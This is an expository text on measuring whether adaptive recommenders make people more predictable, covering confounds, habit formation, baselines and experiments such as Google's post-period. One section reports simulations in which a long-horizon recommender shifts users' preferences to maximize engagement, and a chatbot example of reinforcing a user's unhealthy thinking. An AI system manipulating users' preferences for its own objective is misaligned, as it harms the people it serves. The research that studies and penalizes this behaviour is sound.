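A retrained model usually improves as more of each person's choices are recorded. Suppose a man picks football over cooking 80 per cent of the time and never changes. A simple model estimates this share by counting his past choices, plus one imaginary choice of each kind so that neither option gets a probability of zero. With five real choices, its expected log loss is 0.80 bits. With 100, it is 0.73, close to the 0.72 bits of a forecaster who knows the true share. This fall in loss would make him appear to become more predictable during his first months on the service.

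Fan and colleagues' experiments show the same effect in real data. When they removed 15 ratings per user from the training data, accuracy generally fell. Changing tastes are unlikely to explain the drop, since more than 85 per cent of the users had completed all their ratings within five days. For most models, removing the last 15 ratings reduced accuracy more than removing the first 15. So at every date, the model should learn from the same number of choices, and those choices should be equally recent.

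The training data should include the same number of people at each date, as well as equally long histories, because many recommenders also learn about each person from everyone else. In the Netflix data that Lathia and colleagues examined, the number of users grew exponentially over about six years. A model trained on the later data would have had many more similar people to compare each viewer with, even if it used only 50 ratings from each person.

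A company's score may rise if it starts filtering out irregular clicks before training, even though it has less data and the same users. In *Measuring the Predictability of Recommender Systems Using Structural Complexity Metrics*, Abeliuk, Campos and colleagues (2024) found that when data were scarce, models trained only on the interactions that best fitted the overall pattern of the data consistently beat models trained on all the interactions.

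### People who leave

Suppose a model predicts half of a service's users with 60 per cent accuracy and the other half with 40 per cent, for an average of 50. If half of the second group leave, the average rises to 53.3 per cent, though the model predicts each remaining user as well as before. This is plausible because users whom a recommender predicts badly probably get worse recommendations and so have more reason to quit.

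Arrivals can distort an average just as much. *Averaging Gone Wrong* (2016) studied comments on the discussion site Reddit from 2007 to 2014. Among users who had joined in the same year, comments got steadily longer after an abrupt initial drop, even though the average comment across all users got shorter over time. The paper also found that, from the start, people who stayed for a long time wrote more comments than those who left early, and shorter ones.

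Even if no users join or leave, an average over all choices can shift when some people become more active. If one user is 60 per cent predictable, another is 40 per cent predictable and each makes 100 choices, the average is 50 per cent. If the first user then makes 300 choices, the average rises to 55 per cent. Scoring each person separately and then averaging the scores prevents this.

To deal with departures, researchers can choose a fixed cohort at the start and compare each member's later score with their earlier one. In the example with the two halves, this correctly shows no change. The comparison still covers only those who stayed, so researchers also have to model who drops out. If they know that half of the less predictable group left, they can count each remaining member of that group twice, which brings the average back to 50 per cent.

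This correction assumes that the people who left would have changed in the same way as similar people who stayed. It fails if the change makes people leave. Suppose an app narrows the tastes of half its users and broadens those of the other half, and the second group gets bored and deletes it. Everyone who remains has become more predictable, and no weighting of their records can show how the others changed. Researchers would have to keep offering probe choices to people who have left, which is possible only if they recruited the cohort themselves or kept a way to contact it.

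## How can ordinary habit formation be told apart from the system's influence?

Habit formation makes people more predictable even when no software is learning about them. It is a real change in the person, so probe choices and fixed cohorts don't control for it. It is also hard to separate from an AI system's influence, because people form some habits by using such systems.

### What a habit is

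Psychologists now define a habit as a tendency to respond automatically to a particular cue, which people acquire by repeating the behaviour in a stable context. The context includes the physical surroundings and the time of day, such as the kitchen after lunch. Psychologists used to count any frequent behaviour as a habit, but *Context Stability in Habit Building Increases Automaticity and Goal Attainment* (Stojanovic, Grund and Fries, 2022) points out that this is circular, because frequency then both defines the habit and explains it.

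Stojanovic and colleagues asked 95 students to build a new study habit over six weeks. About half were told to study in the same place and at the same time of day, while the rest had to keep changing both. Students felt a session was more automatic, and achieved more of their goal for it, when its context more closely matched that of earlier ones. The same was true of 218 users of a habit-building app.

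A habit makes a person's behaviour easier to predict for a forecaster who knows the cues. Suppose a woman spends half her free hours on trains and half at home, and listens to podcasts during a random half of each. A year later, she listens in 90 per cent of her train hours and 10 per cent of her hours at home. She still listens half the time, so a model that uses only her overall rate still has a log loss of 1 bit, but the loss of a model that uses her location has fallen from 1 bit to 0.47.

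### Gym visits and handwashing

In *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?*, Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues (2023) measured habit by how well context predicted behavior. They had over 12 million observations of gym attendance and over 40 million of handwashing in hospitals, where radio badges recorded whether staff cleaned their hands on entering or leaving a patient's room.

Their method, Predicting Context Sensitivity, trains a separate model for each person. An earlier version of the analysis appears in Buyalskaya's thesis, *Investigating Drivers of Repeated Behaviors in Field Data* (2021), which covers about 30,000 gym members and 3,100 hospital workers. Each gym model predicted whether a member would come on a given day, using the day of the week, the month, the time since the last visit and recent attendance. The models were LASSO regressions, which drop cues that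 add little to the prediction. On held-out data, they ranked a day with a visit above a day without one 77% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The equivalent figure for hospital workers' handwashing was 78%.

The useful cues varied between people. Saturday raised the forecast for 36 per cent of gym members and lowered it for 29 per cent, so a single model for everyone could have missed many individual routines. The study's supplement, *Context-sensitivity of behavior in field data* (2023), notes that LASSO gives no standard errors, so one can't test whether any two people really differ in this way.

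To follow habits over time, the thesis fitted each gym member's model to the first two weeks of data, then the first four, then the first six, and so on. It then fitted the scores with a curve that rises and levels off, and counted a habit as formed when the curve for habit strength reached 95 per cent of its ceiling. The median time to form a habit was 211 days for the gym and 14 shifts for handwashing. The middle half of gym members took between 85 and 597 days. Caltech's account of the published study gives averages of about six months for the gym and a few weeks for handwashing. Gym habits may take longer partly because exercise is more complex. In *Habits, Quick and Easy*, people rated exercise the most complex of 25 behaviours and handwashing one of the simplest.

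These curves are weaker evidence than the size of the data suggests. In the thesis, the curves fitted only 45 per cent of gym members and 33 per cent of hospital workers well. Each window also contained more data than the one before, which can by itself raise a model's score. Some hospital workers probably had the habit before the badges arrived, and the researchers assumed that the new technology made them rebuild it. The researchers also could not tell from the data whether anyone was acting automatically.

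Questionnaire results suggest a similar curve, though, and they don't depend on how much data a model has. *The temporal trajectories of habit decay in daily life* reviews five studies in which people repeated a new behaviour daily for about three months and rated how habitual it felt. Habit strength typically rose quickly at first and then levelled off.

So people can become more predictable over time without any adaptive AI. If new users of a recommender become more predictable over their first six months, that is roughly what we would expect from habit alone. The same goes for people who settle early into patterns of prompting a chatbot. But the gym models forecast whether someone turned up, not which exercises they did, and Russell's argument is about which items people click on.

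### Did choosing change the person?

Economists face a general version of this problem. Heckman (1981) observes in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* that people who have experienced something, such as unemployment, are more likely to experience it again. The experience may have changed their preferences or circumstances, which he calls true state dependence, or they may have differed from other people all along, which is heterogeneity. Researchers who ignore heterogeneity will mistake it for an effect of the experience and find "spurious state dependence".

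Suppose half of an app's viewers pick cooking over football 80 per cent of the time, the other half do so 20 per cent of the time, and these rates never change. In the pooled data, someone who has just picked cooking picks it again 68 per cent of the time, while someone who has just picked football switches to cooking only 32 per cent of the time. This difference arises because the last choice is evidence of which kind of viewer is choosing, but it looks like a strong effect of the last choice on the next one.

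Heckman explains the possibilities with urns. Each person draws a ball from their own urn, notes its colour and puts it back. If everyone's urn has the same fixed contents, past draws say nothing about future ones. They become informative in three other cases:

- The urns differ between people but never change. This is heterogeneity.
- Everyone starts with the same urn, but drawing a red ball adds more red balls. This is true state dependence, and habits work like this.
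- The contents change at random, whatever the person draws. A new job or a new baby might change someone's viewing in this way.

Distinguishing these cases requires records of the same people over time. If a person's share of red balls is the same early and late, there is no sign of state dependence. If it has changed, the draws may have caused the change, but that still has to be checked. Heckman applied a more general model to married women's employment. He found that for women past their childbearing years, having worked before made current work more likely, even after he accounted for differences between the women. Methods that accounted poorly for those differences greatly exaggerated the effect.

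Even with complete records, we sometimes can't tell whether people's choices form habits or reflect fixed preferences. Suppose each person draws from an urn that starts with one red and one black ball, and each draw adds another ball of the colour drawn. The chance of two reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. If instead the urns never change, and every share of red between 0 and 1 is equally common among people, the chance of two reds is the average of the squared share, which is also 1/3. The two cases give the same probabilities for sequences of any length, so we can't tell them apart from any record of choices.

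Researchers can tell the two apart with an intervention. If they get some people to make a particular choice repeatedly for a month, those people will make it more often afterwards only if repeating a choice makes them more likely to choose it again. Acland and Levy (2014), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, ran a similar experiment, paying people to go to the gym for a limited time. Attendance was still higher after the payments ended, which they interpret as habit formation.

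Another difficulty is that most records begin after the habit has started. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2020), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, estimate shoppers' missing history by assuming that prices and choices have settled into an equilibrium. That assumption is plausible for the established packaged goods they studied, but not for an app that people have just discovered. Researchers studying an app should therefore recruit people before they start using it.

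Even a convincing finding of true state dependence would not answer Russell's question. A woman may watch cooking videos, enjoy them and get into the habit. Or a recommender may respond to her watching one by showing her more until she prefers them to everything else. Both cases are true state dependence, because watching cooking videos has made her more likely to watch them again.

### A similar service that doesn't adapt

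One way to isolate the recommender's influence is to compare its new users with new users of a similar service that doesn't adapt, such as a video app whose editors pick the same clips for everyone. Both groups can form habits, but only the recommender adapts to its users. Suppose both groups start with a log loss of 0.97 bits on the same probe choices, and a year later the loss is 0.60 bits for the recommender's users and 0.75 for the others. Using a video app, together with whatever else happened that year, accounts for a fall of 0.22 bits in both groups. If the groups were otherwise alike, the recommender's adaptation accounts for the further fall of 0.15 bits among its users.

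It may not be possible to tell ordinary habit formation apart from the system's influence when people choose their own apps, since someone who already wants more of the same may prefer the app that provides it. Random assignment solves this problem but can weaken the habits under study because, according to *Time to Form a Habit*, people form stronger habits when they have chosen the behaviour themselves.

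The length of the comparison also matters, because adaptation might make habits form sooner without making them any stronger. In that case, the recommender's users would be more predictable after three months, but the other group would eventually catch up. The gym results suggest that researchers may need to follow both groups for well over a year to see whether the gap closes.

### People who use the service equally often

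An adaptive feed may simply get people to come back more often, which gives them more chances to form a habit. This difference seems to disappear when the comparison is limited to people who use the two services equally often.

But frequency is a poor measure of habit. In Buyalskaya's thesis, one gym member came on ten days in March 2018 and another came on nine, yet the first had a predictability score of about 0.95 and the second had a score of 0.55, barely better than guessing. The correlation between frequency and predictability was −0.11 across all gym members and −0.06 for handwashing. Researchers would also have to match people on how regular their use is, including its time and place.

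Matching people on how often they use the system can also introduce a bias, because the system influences how often they use it. Someone who opens a dull video app 20 times a month is probably keener on videos than someone who opens a very engaging one equally often. Matching would treat these two people as comparable, even though their interest in videos would probably have differed without either app.

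### A change of context

Habits depend on their cues, so they should weaken when the cues disappear. Stojanovic and colleagues cite several examples. Students who moved to another university lost some of their exercise, newspaper and television habits, and the 2020 lockdowns disrupted physical activity in France and Switzerland. After Facebook changed its design, users posted less, especially those who had posted frequently.

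Researchers could test a model that predicts someone's viewing before and after she moves house or changes her phone. If her choices become much harder to predict from the old cues, the predictability probably came from habit. If she still picks football videos over cooking videos as reliably as before, her taste has probably changed regardless of context.

This test can't show what caused the habit. An app may have trained her to watch football in bed, and that habit would also weaken in a new bedroom. A move can also change how much effort a choice takes. When Los Angeles County merged polling places, turnout fell substantially, though more postal votes made up for some of the loss. Voters had lost a familiar cue, but some also had further to travel. The disruption may also be temporary, as some people who drove less after moving house slowly went back to their old habits.

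### A change of reward

A strong habit can continue after the reward has lost its value. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food kept pressing it after researchers mildly poisoned the food. In a study described in the 2023 supplement, people with a strong popcorn habit overate stale popcorn while watching a film in a cinema. They ate less of it in a meeting room, or when they had to use their other hand.

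Buyalskaya and colleagues studied how gym members responded to increased rewards in StepUp, a four-week programme meant to increase their visits. Clearer Thinking describes the basic package as planned workouts, text reminders and a small payment for each visit. Inverse's *Habit Forming* reports that nobody earned more than $1.79 for a visit. Members whose attendance was more predictable responded less to the programme. Katy Milkman, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that people who have formed a habit are "harder to perturb off their course".

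That describes a change within a person, but the StepUp result comes from comparing different people. The predictable members may always have been less interested in small payments, so the result could again reflect heterogeneity. The researchers also tested for a change within individuals by checking whether unusual weather affected gym visits less once a habit had formed. They ran a similar test on handwashing at the end of a shift, when clean hands presumably matter less to the worker. Neither test produced evidence that habits had made people less sensitive to rewards.

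The equivalent test for a recommender would be to make the clips worse for a week and see who keeps watching. Continued watching would suggest habit more than enjoyment, although people may also stay because they have nothing better to watch. The test would not show whether the recommender had created the habit.

### When the system causes the habit

If the question is what the service as a whole does to people, researchers shouldn't subtract habits formed around the system, because the system is partly responsible for them. Some services are designed to create habits. *Digital Behavior Change Intervention Designs for Habit Formation* reviews health apps that do so with reminders and virtual rewards, and increasingly with sensors that detect cues automatically.

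The solution is to separate the effect of using any such service from the effect of its predicting and adapting. Write L for a person's log loss on the same probe choices after a year with no service, with a fixed service or with an adaptive one. Then

L(none) − L(adaptive) = [L(none) − L(fixed)] + [L(fixed) − L(adaptive)]

The left side is the induced predictability with no service as the baseline. The first bracket is the effect of using the service, and the second is the effect of its adaptation. For the woman with the football and cooking clips, the loss was 0.72 bits without the app and 0.29 with it. Suppose she would have picked football 88 per cent of the time with a fixed app, for a loss of 0.53 bits. Then 0.19 of the 0.43 bits that the app induced would come from using a clip app at all, and 0.24 from its adaptation.

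| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Adaptive service and no service | How much more predictable does the service make people, including through habit? |
| Adaptive service and fixed service | How much do predicting and adapting add? |
| The same, among people with equal use | How much do they add, other than by increasing use? |
| Before and after a change of context | How much of the predictability depends on familiar cues? |
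| Before and after a change of reward | How far does the behaviour continue regardless of its reward? |

Russell's claim is about adaptation, so the fixed service is the right baseline. Habits still count as part of the system's influence if adaptation produced them. If an app reminds everyone at nine o'clock, the resulting habit is an effect of use. If the app instead learns when each person is most likely to respond and sends the reminder then, any additional habit is an effect of adaptation. Comparing people with equal use would remove some of that effect and could make the system look less harmful than it is.

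The result also depends on which fixed service researchers choose. A feed that shows everyone the same ten hits may narrow people's tastes more than a recommender does, which would make the effect of adaptation negative. The effect could be positive if the same recommender were compared with a feed in random order.

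## How would users have changed without the system?

Measuring whether a system has made a person more predictable requires knowing what they would have chosen without it, which nobody can observe once they have used it. Researchers have to estimate those choices from other evidence, such as the person's past or other people's behaviour, and different estimates can lead to opposite conclusions.

Researchers can't assume that users would have stayed the same, because tastes change with age, news, friends and whatever is on offer. *Soundtracks of Our Lives* (Golubovikj, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2025) examines musical taste and age using data from Last.fm, a site that records what its members play on services such as Spotify. The data covered 15 years, more than 40,000 people and over 542 million plays, according to *Our favourite songs don't disappear* (2025), an account of the study by the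 Swedish business school JIBS. Nautilus' *Does Musical Taste Narrow with Age?* reports that listening habits narrow as people get older. So the listening of a music app's long-standing users might narrow even if the app had no influence on them. The Last.fm data may also reflect some influence from recommenders, since Spotify makes recommendations.

Narrowing may happen even without ageing. In the simulations in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019), each simulated person consumed increasingly similar items over time without any recommendations. Recommendations reduced this narrowing but made people more like one another.

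### One change, two verdicts

Suppose a man makes probe choices between comedy and news clips. He picks comedy 60 per cent of the time six months before he joins a video app, 70 per cent when he joins, and 80 per cent after a year with the app. The log loss of a model that predicts his choices only from his current rate of picking comedy falls from 0.88 bits when he joins to 0.72 bits a year later.

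If we use his initial preferences as the baseline, we assume he would have stayed at 70 per cent without the app. The induced predictability is then 0.88 − 0.72 = 0.16 bits, so the app has made him more predictable.

If the baseline is his earlier trend, he would have gained another 10 percentage points every six months and reached 90 per cent, with a loss of 0.47 bits. The induced predictability is then 0.47 − 0.72 = −0.25 bits, so the app has made him less predictable.

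Real data can produce the same conflict. Nguyen (2014) measured the variety of films that people rated on MovieLens, using descriptive tags to judge how similar the films were. He dropped each person's first 15 ratings and those from the next three months, because people might still have been rating films they had seen before joining, and divided the rest into blocks of ten. He then compared people who followed the site's recommendations in at least half of their blocks with people who never did.

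Each user's films became more alike over time, which suggests, when users are compared with their own past, that the site narrowed their viewing. But people who took recommendations narrowed less than people who ignored them, which suggests that the recommendations kept their viewing broader. Neither comparison is conclusive. People chose whether to follow recommendations, and those who ignored them may already have been settling on a favourite kind of film. The simulation by Aridor and colleagues could explain Nguyen's results, but it is not independent evidence for them. Both studies also measured the variety of what people consumed rather than how well anyone could forecast it.

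### The user's own past

Using a person's **initial preferences** as the baseline measures how far their preferences have moved since they joined, and assumes that nothing but the system would have changed them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) suggests a fixed starting state as a rough estimate when that state can be recorded and little change is expected. This may be reasonable over a week, but over ten years it attributes every change in a person's preferences to the system, including changes that would have happened without it.

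**The earlier trend carried forward** allows for change, but assumes it would have continued in the same way. A straight line can't be right for long, because after two years it would have the man who likes comedy choosing it 110 per cent of the time. Habits usually level off, so a curve that flattens is more realistic, but the researcher has to decide where it flattens. If it flattens at 75 per cent, the app has made him more predictable by 0.09 bits, but if it flattens at 90 per cent, the app has made him less predictable by 0.25 bits.

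People may also join a service because their tastes have just started to change. If the man downloaded the app after discovering a comedian he loved, his interest was probably rising unusually fast at the time and would have slowed anyway. Extrapolating from a trend also leaves out the effects of later events, such as an election or a new baby.

### People who don't use the system

**Non-users** live through the same elections and seasons as users, so comparing the two groups can account for influences that a trend can't. The comparison assumes that users would have changed in the same way as non-users if they hadn't joined. It measures the combined effect of everything the service does, from its recommendations to the time it takes away from other activities.

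Matching people on age and past viewing makes the two groups more alike, but it can't correct for a difference nobody recorded, such as how much someone wanted a new hobby.

### Simpler versions of the service

**A random recommender** picks items at random, so comparing a system with it isolates the effect of how the system chooses items. But a random feed can also change people. Farquhar and colleagues reran a news simulation by Krueger and colleagues in which readers become more interested in whatever they see. Preferences drifted even under a completely random recommender, and they drifted faster under accurate recommenders, which showed the same topics more often.

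A random feed may also be too dull for people to use. If most of the people assigned to it leave within a week, the few who stay are no longer comparable with ordinary users.

**A popularity list** shows everyone the same popular items, so comparing it with a personalized feed can show what personalization adds. Some US lawmakers have treated such lists as fairly harmless. *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) describes a proposed law that would make platforms liable for some of what their algorithms promote, but would exempt feeds sorted by views, downloads or date, as well as those in alphabetical or random order.

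But popularity partly depends on the recommender. If the recommender promotes a song to a million people, the song rises on the list, and people who see only the list hear it too. Their tastes may then shift in the same direction as those of the recommender's users, and the comparison will miss that part of the effect.

**An older version of the system** can serve as a comparison to show what has changed since an update. When Twitter introduced an algorithmic timeline in 2016, it kept 1 per cent of users on the old one, which listed posts in date order. Date order is a realistic alternative for a service where people follow accounts, but Stray and colleagues note that a list of every new item in date order would be useless on YouTube or Spotify. Date order also has a bias of its own, towards accounts that post often.

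The more serious problem is that an older version includes the results of the system's past influence. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* shows this with a simulation of 100 accounts with interests drawn from the same distribution. For 50 rounds, a ranking algorithm gave some accounts an undeserved boost, and users had a 5 per cent chance of following each account they saw. The researchers then divided the boosted accounts' exposure under the algorithm by their exposure in a date-ordered feed of followed accounts.

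A ratio above one should mean that the algorithm was favouring those accounts. When the boost in the later rounds was small, the ratio was below one, so accounts that still had an advantage looked disadvantaged. Even with a very large boost, the ratio was barely above one. The favoured accounts had gained extra followers during the first 50 rounds, so the date-ordered feed favoured them too.

The same could happen with predictability. Suppose a feed narrows its users' tastes for five years, and the company then moves half of them back to the original version. If the narrowing lasts, both groups will be equally predictable the next day, and the comparison will show no effect.

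### Simulated futures

Researchers can also simulate how users would have changed without the system. They either write a rule for how preferences change or learn one from data, as *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* explains. The simulation software by Lucherini and colleagues includes a hand-written rule that moves a user's tastes slightly towards each item the user chooses.

The result can depend entirely on the assumed rule for how people respond to what they see. Suppose the man who picks comedy 70 per cent of the time gets a random feed with equal amounts of comedy and news. If people drift towards whatever they see, he will move towards 50 per cent and become less predictable. If they accept what suits their existing tastes and reject the rest (biased assimilation), he will move towards 100 per cent and become more predictable. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes,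 in its review of earlier work, that modelling choices strongly affect the results of such simulations.

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed using a platform's logs to learn how users' preferences change. In their model, a user's preferences are part of a hidden internal state. The recommender shows a menu, the user picks an item, and the state changes depending on the previous state and the menu. The logs record the menus and choices but not the preferences, which the method has to infer.

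1. The researchers assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices. They use a version of the logit model, with weights that depend on how well each item matches the user's preferences.
2. They train a neural network on past menus and choices. Given a user's history, the network estimates how likely each possible set of preferences is at the next step. The assumed rule turns this estimate into a forecast of the user's next choice, and training adjusts the network to fit the choices that people actually made.
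3. They simulate a different recommender. It picks a menu, the computer draws a choice from the network's forecast, and both become part of the user's history for the next round. Many such runs give a range of possible futures.

The second step combines the network's estimate with the assumed rule as follows, where u stands for the user's preferences:

P(choice | history, menu) = Σ P(choice | u, menu) × P(u | history), summed over all possible u

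This procedure forecasts what a new recommender would do to existing users, but the old one may already have changed them. To estimate how they would have developed under a different recommender from the start, the researchers train another network to infer users' initial preferences from their later choices, then simulate forward from there. Measuring induced predictability requires this comparison, but these simulations were generally somewhat less accurate than the forecasts.

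"Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems" introduces natural preference shifts as its baseline. Ideally, these are the changes that would occur if a person knew about all the available content and fully controlled how their own preferences developed. No such person exists, so the paper approximates these shifts with a random recommender.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users because they needed to know the users' true preferences. They represented content and preferences as points on a circle, and all users' preferences started near 130 degrees. Users tended to adopt preferences that suited the content they expected to see, and they expected future menus to resemble the current one. To give recommenders an incentive to make users more predictable, the researchers also made users choose less randomly when their preferences were near 80 degrees,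 and much less randomly near 270.

The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximized immediate engagement, with one that used reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over a longer period. A third recommender also maximized longer-term engagement but was penalized during training for moving users away from their initial preferences or from how those preferences would naturally have shifted. The researchers scored the items users chose by how well they matched three sets of preferences: those the users had at the time, those they had started with, and those they would have had under the random recommender.

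| Preferences used for scoring | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Long-horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under a random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

(Some totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.)

The long-horizon recommender's total was 35 per cent lower than the short-sighted one's, which was 40 per cent lower than the penalized one's. The long-horizon recommender scored highest on users' current preferences, but only because it had changed them. Users chose things that they would, on balance, have disliked if their preferences had developed under the random recommender. The penalized version's high total is less surprising, since the researchers had trained it to maximize the same three scores.

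Users also became more predictable under the baseline, a random recommender. They drifted towards the weaker of the two predictable points, at 80 degrees, while the long-horizon recommender drove them to the stronger one, at 270 degrees. The paper doesn't report log losses, but they follow from its choice rule. On a menu with equal amounts of all 36 types of content, a user's choice has an entropy of about 4.9 bits at 80 degrees and about 3.7 bits at 270 degrees. For a user who moved from the starting point to 270 degrees, only the 1.2-bit difference would count as induced predictability under this baseline.

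The experiment shows that the method can work, but it doesn't show that real recommenders behave this way. The researchers chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would gain from changing its users, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ. Real people's preferences also depend on much more than the content they expect to see. The assumed choice rule may be wrong, though a moderately wrong rule did little damage in their tests. The wrong rule also made the network worse at forecasting choices, which researchers could detect in real data.

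The 35 and 40 per cent figures come from calculations that used the simulated users' true rules of change. When the researchers scored the same recommenders with the learned network instead, the long-horizon one's total rose from 6.33 to 8.91 and the penalized one's fell from 16.05 to 14.87. The penalized one still scored higher, but the gap between them was more than a third smaller.

It also had favourable training data. Half of its examples came from a recommender that, 80 per cent of the time, showed the same even mix of content as the random recommender. Most companies probably have few such records, so their networks would have to forecast how users respond to a kind of feed those users have hardly ever seen.

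Measuring predictability requires only choices, so one could train a network to simulate behaviour directly, without the hidden preferences or the assumed choice rule. But simulated people are only as predictable as the network makes them. A forecaster with the fixture list has a loss of 0.68 bits on the woman who watches more football on match days. A network without the list would simulate her as choosing football at random with a probability of 60 per cent, which gives a loss of 0.97 bits. Comparing this simulated baseline with her real choices would show 0.29 bits of induced predictability, even if the app had no effect on her. It is safer to use the same network to simulate behaviour both with and without the system.

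### The baseline as a choice of values

Once researchers specify a baseline, the difference in bits is a factual matter. But the baseline determines which changes people will blame on the system, and choosing it depends partly on values.

Saying that an AI system influenced someone requires a baseline for comparison. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use how the person would have developed if the system had always done nothing, though they admit that this is hard to define in practice. For a feed, doing nothing might mean a blank page, a random selection or a list in date order. For an AI assistant, it might mean that the user turns to a search engine, asks a friend or gives up.

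One of their examples is Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and initially endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. If the baseline is his initial preferences, a chatbot that encourages those patterns may appear to have had no influence, even if he would have come to question them without it. If the baseline is his natural development, this chatbot would count as having held him back. But any chatbot that helped him more than time alone would also count as an influence, and people's natural development is not necessarily good for them.

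The mathematics can't determine which baseline is right. Carroll and colleagues give another example, in which a system can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist who is then glad to see more conspiracy theories. They point out that one can keep the same mathematical structure and change only the story so that the influence seems desirable.

Other baselines also favour some interests over others. Comparing a system with its previous version leaves out any effect the company had on its users before the update, which favours the company. If the baseline is a popularity list, majority taste counts as neutral, which may seem odd to someone with unusual tastes.

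Even natural preference shifts combine two different ideas: the ideal of a fully informed person who freely controls their own tastes, and a random feed, which only removes the recommender's choices. A music lover who knew every song might go straight to a few favourites and become very predictable, whereas a random feed might keep her tastes broad. Compared with the random feed, an app that helped her find those favourites would appear to have made her more predictable than she would naturally have been, even though she would have chosen the same songs with full information.

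### When almost everyone uses the system

"Without the system" can mean that one person stops using it while everyone else continues, or that it doesn't exist at all. These are different baselines if users affect non-users. Someone who has never opened TikTok may still hear songs that became hits there, watch programmes edited like TikTok videos and take advice from friends who use it. People also change what they post when algorithms change, as Stray and colleagues note, so even the Twitter users on the old timeline may have been reading posts written for the new one.

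Suppose everyone's log loss would be 0.90 bits if a video service didn't exist. The service lowers its users' loss to 0.60 bits, and their influence lowers non-users' loss to 0.75. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of 0.15 bits, half of the full 0.30. This correctly measures the difference it makes if one person stays away, but it understates the service's effect on society. If the influence on non-users grew until their loss was also 0.60 bits, the comparison would show no effect, even though the service had made everyone more predictable.

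The comparison can also exaggerate the service's effect on its users. If non-users react against what is popular on the service and seek out unusual films, they may become less predictable than they would have been if the service didn't exist.

Users also affect one another. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* models many people whose tastes shift in response to a single recommender that learns from all of them. When some people's tastes change, the recommender changes what it shows the others. People who get a fixed or random feed avoid this influence, but they can still hear about recommended videos from their friends.

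Non-users also become harder to compare with users as they become rarer. If half the population uses a service, researchers can probably find a similar non-user for most users. If 95 per cent use it, there are 19 users for every non-user, and the remaining 5 per cent are more likely to be unusual, perhaps because they are much older, can't afford a phone or object to the service on principle.

Researchers could study people in places where the service isn't available, but those people may differ in language, income and choice of media. Researchers could also use records from before the service existed, which it can't have influenced. Those records would show how people's tastes used to develop, but researchers would have to assume that tastes would have kept developing the same way without the service.

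## Which experiments can isolate the system's influence?

Random assignment solves much of the baseline problem. If chance decides who uses a system, the people who don't use it show how the others would have developed without it. But the two groups may click on different things just because they are shown different things. To find out whether the people themselves have changed, researchers have to then give everyone the same experience for a period.

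### Random assignment and a common test

For a video app, the experiment could go like this:

1. Researchers recruit people who have never used the app and give them probe choices from menus that no recommender influenced.
2. They assign each person at random to the adaptive app, to a fixed version in which editors pick the clips, or to no app.
3. They leave everyone in place for several months.
4. They then give all three groups the same experience for a few weeks and repeat the probe choices, drawing new options by the same rule.
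5. They train and test the same kind of model on each group's new choices, with equally many choices per person, and compare the scores.

Suppose the model predicts 40 per cent of choices correctly in every group at the start, both in the app and on the probe menus. Months later, it predicts 55 per cent correctly inside the adaptive app and 42 per cent inside the fixed one. On the probe menus, which are the same for everyone, it predicts 43 and 41 per cent. The gap between the groups is 13 points in the app but only 2 on the probe menus, so the other 11 points depended on what the app was showing.

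The group without the app is the hardest to maintain, because researchers can pay people to stay away but can't force them to. If a fifth of the group uses the app anyway, the measured effect shrinks to about four-fifths of its real size. Dropping those people from the analysis would make things worse, since they are probably the most interested in videos and similar people in the other groups would still be included. It is better to compare the groups as they were randomly assigned and correct for the shrinkage.

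When almost everyone already uses a service, researchers may be unable to recruit new users. They can instead ask some existing users to stop, but that measures how much of the service's influence wears off, which may be much less than its total influence.

### Google's post-period

Google engineers developed the common test period to study how people's willingness to click on search ads changes over months, depending on the ads they have seen (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*). They couldn't measure this from clicks during an experiment, because the immediate effect of showing different ads was often much larger than the slow change in users, and seasons and software updates kept altering that immediate effect. They tried to correct for this with statistical models and found it basically impossible.

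They solved this by ending the experiment with a post-period, in which both groups get identical treatment. Any difference that remains must come from what the groups experienced earlier. They also treated both groups identically at the start, to check that the groups were alike.

A post-period produces no results until the experiment is over, so the researchers added a way to track the change as it happens. Each day, they drew a new random set of users from a large pool that normally had the old version and gave them the new version for that day only. These users had the same version as the long-term group but hadn't used it before. The difference between the two groups on a given day shows how much the long-term group has changed so far.

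They followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads in this way. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. The studies usually lasted about three months. The effects on smartphones were strong enough that Google cut the number of ads in its mobile interface by about half over two years.

This is good evidence that a service can change how people respond to it, and that an experiment can detect the change. The engineers checked their set-up for errors, and the quality of the ads predicted the direction of the change, which would be unlikely if the differences were an artefact. But they measured average click rates for whole groups, not how well anyone could forecast an individual's clicks.

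### When the system remembers its users

Putting everyone on the same software isn't enough if the recommender is personalized. If the adaptive app has been personalized to a woman who likes football, it will keep showing her football in the post-period, while someone from the fixed app gets a general selection. The daily comparison has the same flaw, because the app has much more data on the long-term users than on the one-day users. *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems* (Munro, Jones and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem of measuring what users have learned when the system is personalized.

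The simplest remedy is to show everyone the same menus. If participants have to use the adaptive app in the post-period, they should all start with a blank profile, without their old subscriptions, saved lists or viewing history.

People may also react to the switch itself. Someone who loses a personalized feed may click around erratically for a few days, while someone already on the fixed version notices nothing. This would make the first group look less predictable than it is. Researchers can wait for the reaction to fade, but any real change in the users may fade too. Testing people several times during the post-period helps, as does using a format new to all the groups.

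### Microsoft's estimator of user learning

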